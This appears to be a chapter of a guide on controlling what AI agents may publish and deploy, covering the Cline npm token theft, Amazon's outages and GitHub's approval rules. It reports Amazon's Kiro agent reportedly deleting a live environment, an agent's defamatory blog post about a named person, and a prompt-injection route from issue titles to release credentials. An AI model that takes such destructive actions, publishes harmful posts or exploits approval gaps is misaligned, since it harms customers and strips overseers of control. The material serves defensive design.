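Standing permission to publish is reasonable under these conditions:

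- **The permission names the destination and the kind of post.** "Test results in the team channel" is specific enough to enforce, while "blog about your work" is not.
- **Readers cannot do much damage by relying on a wrong post.** Advice on passwords, payments or access to data fails this condition, even on a small internal forum. So does publishing a software package that other people's computers may install automatically.
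- **A correction can reach the same audience.** This is realistic in a team channel, but much less so on a public website that strangers copy and discuss.
- **Posts about identifiable people go to an approver.** The person discussed has not agreed to the experiment and may have no way to contact whoever runs it.
- **A named person reads the posts soon afterwards and can stop the agent.** GitHub makes the holder of a machine account responsible for what the account does, but MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous even when coming forward.
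- **The permission expires.** Renewing it every month or so gives the company a chance to notice that the agent has moved on to other subjects.

Software can check some of these conditions without a language model. The web address of MJ Rathbun's article included Shambaugh's full name, so a rule that held back any blog post naming a GitHub user would probably have caught it. The rule would work badly for comments on pull requests, where people routinely address each other by name.

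Reading a random sample of posts is a weaker safeguard. A person who reads one post in 20 will soon notice an error that appears in every test report, but has only a 5% chance of selecting a single defamatory article, and would read it only after it was published.

A company could give its agent standing permission to post internal forum answers on harmless subjects, such as where to find a document, and have it save the rest as drafts. The Meta answer would not have qualified, because an employee could use it to change who had access to sensitive data. The company would have to sort answers by what a reader might do with them, since a short reply to a routine question can still cause a serious incident.

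## The Cline package release and control of publishing credentials

A company should not give an agent standing permission to publish software packages, and it also has to keep publishing credentials away from agents that do other work. On February 17, 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The person used a token that Cline's developers thought they had revoked eight days earlier. An automated job that used an AI agent to sort bug reports had left the token exposed.

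### The report, the response and the release

The two main accounts, Cline's *Post-mortem* and Adnan Khan's *Clinejection*, agree on nearly all the facts. Khan, whose online name is adnanthekhan, is the security researcher who reported the weakness.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds a job in which Claude reads and sorts new issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on GitHub |
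| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, through GitHub and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the job and starts replacing its credentials, but it deletes the wrong npm token |
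| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold Cline credentials that still work, and Khan forwards the message to Cline |
| February 11 | Cline replies that it has revoked every earlier token |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody uses the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| February 17, about 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the right token |

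The weakness existed for 50 days, and Cline had Khan's report for the last 39 of them. The damage was small. The unauthorized version was the newest on npm for about eight hours, and it differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun ran on. Deprecating a version only warns people who are about to install it, so those who had already installed this one had to remove OpenClaw themselves.

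Neither account proves how the thief got the token. Khan calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious route, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also qualifies the point with "reportedly".

### Checking that an old token no longer works

After deleting the wrong token, Cline opened npm's token management page for its organization. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not cover the exposed one. Cline doesn't explain why, but the token may have belonged to an individual maintainer's account.

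Cline also checked every version published during the exposure, including 41 on npm, and found no unauthorized releases. This was correct on February 11, but it showed only that nobody had misused the token yet. The anonymous message should have prompted a direct test. It was apparently half wrong, since it also mentioned a credential for Open VSX, a registry of editor extensions, which Cline had successfully replaced. Trying both old tokens would have shown within minutes which of them still worked.

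For a publishing token, the test could go like this:

1. Identify the token that the release job actually uses, by comparing fingerprints (short codes computed from each token) rather than names.
2. Make a harmless request with it, such as asking npm which account it belongs to. The request should succeed.
3. Delete the token.
4. Repeat the same request. It should now fail because npm no longer recognizes the token.
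5. Overwrite the old token in the place where the job stores it.

The request in step 2 has to succeed first because a mistyped token would also fail in step 4 and give a false pass. Overwriting the stored secret comes last because GitHub never displays a secret again once it is stored, so a company that replaces it first may have no copy left to test. At Cline, the request in step 4 would have succeeded and revealed the mistake on February 9. Cline now requires staff to verify each replacement against the credential itself.

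### How an issue-sorting job came within reach of a release token

Cline ran the job on GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, called workflows, on machines called runners. Whenever anyone opened an issue, a workflow gave Claude the issue's title and permission to run shell commands. A title could contain a prompt injection, so Cline compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user shell access.

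The issue-sorting workflow was allowed to read the code and edit issues, but it could not change the code and held no publishing token. However, it shared a cache (storage where workflows keep downloaded components to save time) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Somebody who controlled the issue-sorting workflow could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would then run them with access to its publishing tokens.

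Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases. Khan explains that two of the registries Cline used tie a token to the publisher, not to one product. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and ordinary versions.

| Boundary | Cline's arrangement | An arrangement that separates sorting from release |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One publisher for nightly and ordinary releases | A second publisher, with its own package name, for nightly versions |
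| Stored secrets | The nightly workflow held tokens that could publish ordinary releases | The nightly workflow can publish only the nightly package |
| Shared build storage | Issue sorting and nightly releases used one cache | Release workflows build without a cache |
| Runners | The agent had a temporary machine, on which it could run any command | A temporary machine, and an agent that can only read issues and suggest labels |

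Temporary runners alone were not enough, because the cache remained after each runner shut down. Cline has since removed its issue-sorting workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. In June, GitHub announced a narrower protection for all its users in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Workflows that outsiders can start may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This restriction appears to cover workflows that start when a stranger opens an issue.

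Cline did require a maintainer's approval for ordinary releases, as it told Khan on February 10. But the requirement applied to the release workflow on GitHub, and anyone holding the token could publish a package to npm without running that workflow. Approval has to be enforced where the release happens, in this case at the registry, or someone with a stolen credential can bypass it.

### Trusted publishing

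Trusted publishing lets a workflow publish without a stored token. It uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. With GitHub, according to npm's documentation, it works as follows:

1. A maintainer opens the package's settings on npm and names the GitHub account, the repository and the workflow file that may publish.
2. When a workflow runs, it obtains a signed, short-lived statement of its identity from GitHub.
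3. npm's command-line program sends the statement to the registry, which compares it with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, the registry accepts the upload.
5. If both the code and the package are public, npm attaches provenance, a signed record of where and how the workflow built the package.

GitHub, which owns npm, made trusted publishing generally available in July 2025, according to *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*. Cline could therefore have used it before the theft, but switched only afterwards. The feature now also works with two other build services, GitLab and CircleCI, but not with runners that a company hosts itself.

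The grant behind these short-lived credentials does not expire, like a refresh token with no expiry date. There is no stored token to cancel, so revoking the grant means deleting the settings.

Unused settings are an exception. Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, reports that they now expire unless the workflow publishes successfully within 48 hours. The first successful publish ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity. Until then, they presumably rely on its name, which could later belong to someone else. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes an earlier naming flaw in the same feature.

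After a maintainer adopts trusted publishing, older tokens keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them, unless the maintainer selects a setting that disallows tokens for the package. A company that forgets to revoke an old token is in the same position as Cline was on February 9. GitHub limited the lifetime of publishing tokens to 90 days (*npm security update*, 2025), but the thief in the Cline case needed only eight days.

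Some npm access tokens skip two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), these tokens can no longer change a package's maintainers or its trusted publishing settings. GitHub also plans to stop them from publishing directly, starting around January 2027.

### Releases with a valid identity that nobody wanted

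Trusted publishing would probably have prevented the February 17 release, because an intruder would have had no token to keep and use a week later. The intruder would have had to publish while still able to run code in Cline's release workflow, and Cline closed the known route to doing so on February 9.

Trusted publishing gives much less protection while an intruder can still reach the workflow. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of open-source web libraries that already used trusted publishing. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attackers stole no npm token. They altered files in a shared cache, and the real release workflow loaded the files and published the malicious versions under its own identity. TanStack explained that trusted publishing "has no per-publish review" and that any code in the approved workflow can obtain permission to publish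 (quoted in AppSec Santa, 2026).

A month later, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published at least 32 malicious packages, according to Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attackers put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches, and npm accepted it. The protection on the main branch did not apply because the attackers never touched that branch. npm's required settings include a repository and a workflow file but not a branch, although a maintainer can add a GitHub environment with deployment reviewers.

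The malicious packages in the Red Hat case carried valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a compromised package in September did too. Investigators can still use provenance to trace a version to a particular workflow run. But provenance only records how a package was produced, and none of these projects had decided to release the malicious versions.

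Stronger proof of a person's identity has a similar limit. An attacker took over the logged-in session of a maintainer of Axios, a popular library for web requests. Adventures in Nodeland points out that provenance would have shown the maintainer's identity, not the attacker's.

### Staged publishing

Staged publishing adds a release approval at the registry. npm's documentation describes the steps:

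1. A workflow uploads a finished package to a staging area. This does not require 2FA, so an automated job can do it.
2. npm scans the package for malware and keeps the approval button disabled until the scan ends.
3. A maintainer can view the details or download the package to inspect it.
4. The maintainer approves or rejects it. Approval requires 2FA, after which the version becomes public.

The workflow's identity cannot approve anything, so an agent that controls the workflow can prepare a release but not complete it. Each approval covers only one uploaded file, so if the workflow uploads a corrected file, a maintainer has to approve it separately.

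Staged publishing became generally available on May 22, 2026, three months after the Cline release, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*. In August, InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) described trusted and staged publishing as optional and unevenly adopted. In September, the defaults changed so that new trusted publishing settings allow staging and a maintainer has to opt in to direct publishing, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Settings from before May 20 still allow direct publishing, so an older project gets no protection until somebody changes them.

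A package can have up to ten sets of trusted publishing settings, and npm accepts a release if any one of them matches. One old set that permits direct publishing therefore lets a release skip staging, even if the other nine permit only staging. Maintainers also have to check a separate permission for tags, the labels that direct users to a version. Moving a tag can give users a different version without a new upload, so it is also a release action. npm leaves this permission off by default, but a workflow that has it can move tags without a maintainer's approval.

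Staging a package that does not exist yet makes its name public, because npm publishes an empty placeholder under that name. The contents stay private, but a company preparing an unannounced product should choose a package name that doesn't reveal it.

If the workflow can only stage releases and tokens are disallowed, an attacker cannot publish a release with a stolen workflow identity alone. A commenter quoted by InfoQ notes that the attacker would also have to pass a maintainer's separate 2FA check. The two checks work like the two keys to Saltzer and Schroeder's safe-deposit box, provided that the workflow cannot access the maintainer's key. A coding agent on the maintainer's computer could start the approval command, so the 2FA proof should come from a device the agent does not control.

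### What an approver might miss

The 2FA check confirms that a maintainer is present, but not that they have examined the package. An ordinary test could easily have missed the change in Cline's version 2.3.0, because the program behaved exactly like the previous version. The package might also have passed a malware scan, because OpenClaw is legitimate software. A maintainer who compared the package with the previous version would have seen one new line. Asking whether anyone at Cline had planned a release for 3:26 a.m. would have been an even simpler check.

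That question would have been less useful at TanStack, where the malicious versions came from a genuine run of the release workflow. A maintainer expecting a new version would have found one waiting. To catch the attack, they would have had to inspect the package, for instance by comparing it with one built on a clean machine without the cache.

Large projects may have many packages to approve at once. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 package versions with one 2FA check. If inspecting each version takes two minutes, inspecting a full batch takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, while approving it takes a few seconds. npm instructs maintainers to inspect the contents first but cannot check whether they did. Batch approval makes sense for packages that a project always releases together, if software has already compared each one with its source and listed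 the differences.

An attacker who takes over the maintainer's account may be able to approve the package themselves. A commenter in InfoQ's article described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author, which would have allowed a password reset. npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a 2FA recovery code. That gives the real owner time to object, but the commenter doubted it would have helped in this case. A second maintainer who is notified of such changes would be more likely to spot them than an author who no longer reads that email.

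Users have some protection if a bad version gets through. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* that npm version 12 no longer runs dependencies' installation scripts unless the user allows them. The Cline release relied on such a script, so this default would probably have kept OpenClaw off most machines. It would not have stopped malicious code in the Cline program itself, which would have run the first time a developer opened Cline.

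## Who may deploy, from the Amazon outages to GitHub's deployment rules

npm can hold back a package until a maintainer approves it. A company that runs its own service faces a similar decision each time it deploys, which means putting a new version or setting into use on the live system. Two outages at Amazon reportedly followed changes that reached live systems without a formal approval. An AI agent made one of those changes with an engineer's permissions.

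### The December 2025 outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend. It affected one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions, in mainland China. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's account of a February Financial Times report. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to review their changes, according to The Decoder's summary of the same report.

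Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role, or named set of permissions, had been too broad, and the company argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon calling AI's involvement a "coincidence". In its reply, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

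The two explanations are compatible, since the role gave too much access and the agent used it. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. But a company often leaves an engineer with more access than the job needs because it trusts the engineer not to use it. An agent that takes over the role gets the same access without having earned that trust.

The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is at least partly about which division it happened in.

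Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", but it does not explain whether a colleague reviews the grant of access or each change made with it. If colleagues review only the grant, an engineer with approved access could still let an agent delete an environment.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On March 5, a six-hour failure kept them from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, puts the losses at 120,000 orders for the March 2 incident and 6.3 million for the March 5 one.

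The same report attributes the March 2 incident partly to Q, Amazon's AI assistant. It attributes the larger March 5 incident to a production change that somebody deployed without the formal documentation and approval process, and does not mention AI as a cause. Amazon therefore had an approval process, but its systems did not enforce it. Cline had the same problem, because anyone holding the npm token could bypass its release workflow.

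Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting the engineers' error spread further than it should have. Roytburg reports that an internal document initially named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. The deletion could mean the claim was wrong or embarrassing.

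Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon, mocks the company's distinction between code written by an AI and a mistake an engineer made on an AI's advice. The distinction hardly matters for release approval, because a bad change does the same damage in either case.

The new approval rules are also in dispute. Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this. But Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that internal documents describe temporarily tighter rules for critical systems. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

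| Rule | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access | AWS, after the December outage | Amazon announced it |
| Two reviewers, a documented approval and automated reliability checks, for 90 days | About 335 retail systems that directly affect customers | Reported from internal documents |
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by less senior engineers | Retail engineering | Reported, and denied by Amazon |

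Amazon's denial concerns rules aimed at engineers who use AI, so it does not contradict the 90-day rules, which apply to a change whether or not AI helped write it. This design is more sensible because a rule only for AI-assisted changes would depend on engineers admitting they had used AI, and would have missed the March 5 change if no AI was involved.

### How GitHub separates writing code from deploying it

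GitHub's rules can require two human decisions before an agent's work reaches the live system. Suppose the lamp company keeps its online shop's code on GitHub and asks an agent to add delivery prices for the new lamp.

1. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes. A branch rule prevents it from writing to the main branch.
2. The agent opens a pull request, and automated tests run on the proposed change.
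3. A person reviews the code and approves it. GitHub does not accept an approval from the account that opened the pull request. The company can also have GitHub discard an approval when somebody adds new code.
4. Somebody merges the change into the main branch, which starts the deployment workflow.
5. The workflow asks to use the "production" environment, GitHub's term for a deployment target with its own rules and secrets. GitHub pauses the job.
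6. A named reviewer approves the deployment. Only then can the job read the secrets stored in that environment, as GitHub explains, and log in to the company's servers. If the reviewer rejects it, the workflow fails.

Step 3 is a work approval and step 6 is a release approval. The pause in step 5 is effective because the job lacks the credential to deploy, so an agent that ignores its instructions still can't reach the servers. But the company must store the credential only in the protected environment. If it also keeps a copy among the repository's general secrets, other workflows can use that copy without deployment approval.

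A company can list up to six people or teams as deployment reviewers on GitHub, which makes it easier to find someone who is available. GitHub requires approval from only one of them, however many are listed.

GitHub originally let reviewers approve deployments they had started themselves. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option that requires a different person to sign off, but a company must turn it on. The option compares accounts, so it can fail when an agent deploys. If a developer tells an agent to deploy and the agent uses its own account, GitHub records the agent as having started the deployment. The developer can then approve it, although only one person has made any decision.

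GitHub closed a similar gap for its own coding agent, Copilot. When it launched in May 2025, the agent could push only to branches it had created, and a developer who had asked it for a pull request could not give the required approval. Automated workflows on the agent's pull requests also needed a person's permission to run. These limits apply only to that product. An agent that a developer runs on a laptop with the developer's own login can do whatever the developer can, as Kiro reportedly could at Amazon. If the developer is a deployment reviewer, the agent might be able to approve a deployment, because GitHub accepts approvals from programs as well as through its website.

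Administrators can bypass the environment's rules and force waiting jobs to proceed, unless the company has configured the environment to prevent it. The bypass is useful if the shop fails at 3 a.m. and the only reviewer is asleep, because somebody has to be able to deploy a repair. But an agent with an administrator's credential can also use it when there is no emergency. Turning the bypass off does not fully solve the problem, since an administrator can turn it on again. The company should keep administrator credentials away from agents and alert a second person whenever somebody uses the bypass or changes the rules.

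### Version A is reviewed and version B goes out

Even with a separate release approval, the wrong version can go out if the approval doesn't identify the intended version precisely enough. It is safer to approve a specific artifact by its digest, or fingerprint. The next table shows a reviewer at the lamp company approving the same deployment in two ways, with digests shortened to four characters.

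| Time | Event | Approval that names only the branch | Approval that names the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent pushes version A, and the build system packages it | | The package has the digest 7c1e |
| 10:20 | The reviewer tests version A | | |
| 10:30 | The reviewer approves the deployment | "Deploy the branch lamp-shop" | "Deploy 7c1e to the US shop between 10:30 and 11:00; if orders fail, restore 51ab" |
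| 10:34 | The agent pushes version B, which fixes a typo and also changes the delivery price from $9 to $0 | Still applies | Does not cover B, whose digest is d904 |
| 10:35 | The deployment job runs | Fetches the newest version and releases B | Releases A, and would refuse B |

This can happen without anyone attacking the company. The agent may have fixed the typo because the reviewer mentioned it, and the branch is still the one the reviewer approved.

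The digest alone stops version B, and the other parts of the approval prevent different mistakes. The target stops version A from going to the company's Canadian shop, where $9 would be in the wrong currency. The time window stops somebody from using the approval days later. A lot can change while a deployment waits for a reviewer, which GitHub allows for up to 30 days.

The rollback plan matters if version A turns out to be faulty. Restoring the previous version, 51ab, is also a release, but the person on call at 11:40 should not have to find the reviewer first, so the approval can permit that one restoration for longer than the original window, say until the end of the day. The reviewer should check beforehand that the restoration would work, because if version A changes how the shop's database stores orders, 51ab may be unable to read them.

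GitHub's standard approval falls between the two columns. It applies to one workflow run, which started from one saved version of the code. But a developer can write the workflow so that it fetches whatever is newest on the branch, or a package labelled "latest", and the approved run then releases something else. The reviewer sees the name of the environment and can add a comment, so the company has to add the remaining checks itself. The company can build the package once, show its digest to the reviewer, and have the deployment program compare the digests just before deploying it. If the company rebuilds the package after approval, the new build may differ from the one the reviewer approved.

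A matching digest proves only that the package is the approved one, so the company still needs provenance and a build process that outsiders cannot alter.

### Two NIST controls

These arrangements implement two older requirements from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies must follow and many companies adopt.

AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organization to identify and document the duties that should be split among different people, and to set up access to match. For the lamp company, writing the change, reviewing it and approving its deployment would be separate duties. A policy that forbids engineers from approving their own deployments does not meet the access requirement if their accounts still let them do so.

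CM-5, the control on access restrictions for change, requires an organization to define, document, approve and enforce limits on who can change a system. Optional additions include two-person approval for selected changes and limits on production privileges, with reviews at set intervals. By Amazon's account, the December outage was a failure to limit access, because a role allowed changes that it should not have. The March 5 outage shows why organizations must also enforce the limits they set.

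Both controls establish who approves a deployment, but not exactly what is being approved. Neither specifies a digest or a time window, so an organization could comply with both and still approve deployments by branch name.

### Evidence against heavy approval

Before coding agents existed, DORA, a software delivery research program now part of Google, found little benefit in requiring approval from people outside the team. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported from DORA's surveys that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or change board delivered software and recovered from failures more slowly, and that their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. DORA's 2019 report found that organizations with such formal processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

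The surveys show only a correlation, and a company may set up a change board because it has suffered many failures. DORA still recommended that teams review each other's code and automate their tests. It criticized approval that usually came days later, from people too far from the work to judge it. A colleague who approves a deployment on GitHub within the hour is much closer to what DORA recommended.

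*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal after ten months.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
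| Developers acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier rates apply to early 2025, the number no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

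Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of follow-up fixes stayed flat. This may mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, though He and colleagues are more cautious and call these measures coarse. A shop that mistakenly charges $0 for delivery will eventually reverse the change, but a role with too many permissions can go unnoticed for years if nobody misuses it. The study also covers only one company, which had a large AI budget and new automated review tools, and it measured approval of code rather than deployments.

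Practice is less uniform in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these, pull requests from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while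 the reverse was true for work done without AI.

People at Amazon disagree about human approval. Three months after the retail division added reviewers, the company's top security engineer argued that human approval breaks down under repetition, because "humans are not terribly consistent" (Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Pressure to use AI adds to the amount of work to review. Engadget mentions an Amazon target of having 80% of developers use AI weekly, but by November the company's guidelines for engineers emphasized results for customers over how much AI they use, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*.

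### Approving fewer deployments more carefully

If reviewers don't have time to check every change, a company can have them check only the ones that could do the most harm. Suppose the lamp company's agents produce 400 changes a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours. If 20 of the changes can affect payments, prices or customer data, reviewing only those would take 5 hours. Amazon's 90-day rules work this way, covering only about 335 systems.

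The company should assign each change a risk tier based on what it can affect rather than its size, because a one-character edit can change the delivery price. Ordinary software can assign the tier from the files and servers involved, and neither the agent nor a developer in a hurry should be able to lower it. The main danger is that a change in the lowest tier has an unexpected effect, so even that tier needs some protection.

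Automated checks provide part of it. Unlike a tired reviewer, they can apply the same rule to all 400 changes, for example by refusing any deployment that deletes an environment or sets a price to zero. But they catch only what somebody thought to check, and passing them does not settle whether the company wants the release, as Santos-Grueiro's coding experiment with staging and production showed. Treadwell planned to combine fixed rules with AI-based safeguards at Amazon, according to NDTV.

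Gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that the checks miss. A company sends a new version to a small share of customers, watches for errors, and continues only if there are none. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in about six hours, or roughly 525,000 every half hour. If the faulty change had first reached 1% of customers and somebody had stopped it after half an hour, the loss would have been about 5,250 orders, assuming the losses were spread evenly. An approver who knows that a version will start at 1% can also decide faster, because a mistake would affect fewer customers at first.

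Gradual rollout works for changes that a company can apply to some customers and not others. It doesn't work for deleting an environment, although Amazon's division into regions did confine the December outage to one of them. For deletions, a delay like the one Railway introduced is more useful. Gradual rollout doesn't help with disclosures either, since the first 1% of readers can copy a secret.

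### Whether a second AI can approve a release

AI already reviews more pull requests than people do at the company that He and colleagues studied, which raises the question of whether an AI reviewer could replace the second person.

An AI reviewer can be better than a person at finding faults, as Anthropic's test with planted commands showed. But two reviewers catch more faults than one only if they miss different things. If each misses 10 serious faults in 100, about one gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but all 10 do when they overlook the same faults. An agent and a reviewer that run on the same model, read the same misleading wiki page and accept the same description of the change are likely to be closer to the second case.

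A company can make the reviewer more independent by using a model from a different developer, withholding the first agent's explanation, as Anthropic does in auto mode, and giving the reviewer a credential that the first agent cannot use. The two agents may still miss the same faults, so the company should measure how often this happens by planting known faults and counting how many get past both.

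AI review also doesn't seem to remove the pressure on people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no evidence that it eliminates the difficulties caused by a larger volume of AI-written code. The results are correlations, and the interviews suggest that having too many pull requests leads teams to adopt AI review. In the survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their own review, while at most 23% let it write review comments autonomously. The more common use leaves the decision to a person and may help that person decide better.

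Even a reviewer that finds every fault in the code might not know other facts that affect the release, such as a retailer's exclusive right to sell the lamp. NIST's AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals, so it is hard to argue that a second agent satisfies it. If one engineer controls both agents, one compromised account is enough to write a change, approve it and deploy it.

For low-risk releases, a company can still let an AI reviewer give the final go-ahead if a person has decided in advance what may be released. A manager might write a rule that corrections to the help pages may go out at any time if the tests pass, the reviewer finds no change to prices or policies, and the rollout starts at 1%. The AI reviewer then judges only whether a release fits the rule, and the manager remains the approver. For a change to payments, the lamp company should use the AI reviewer's findings as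 evidence and have a person who did not request the change approve the digest.
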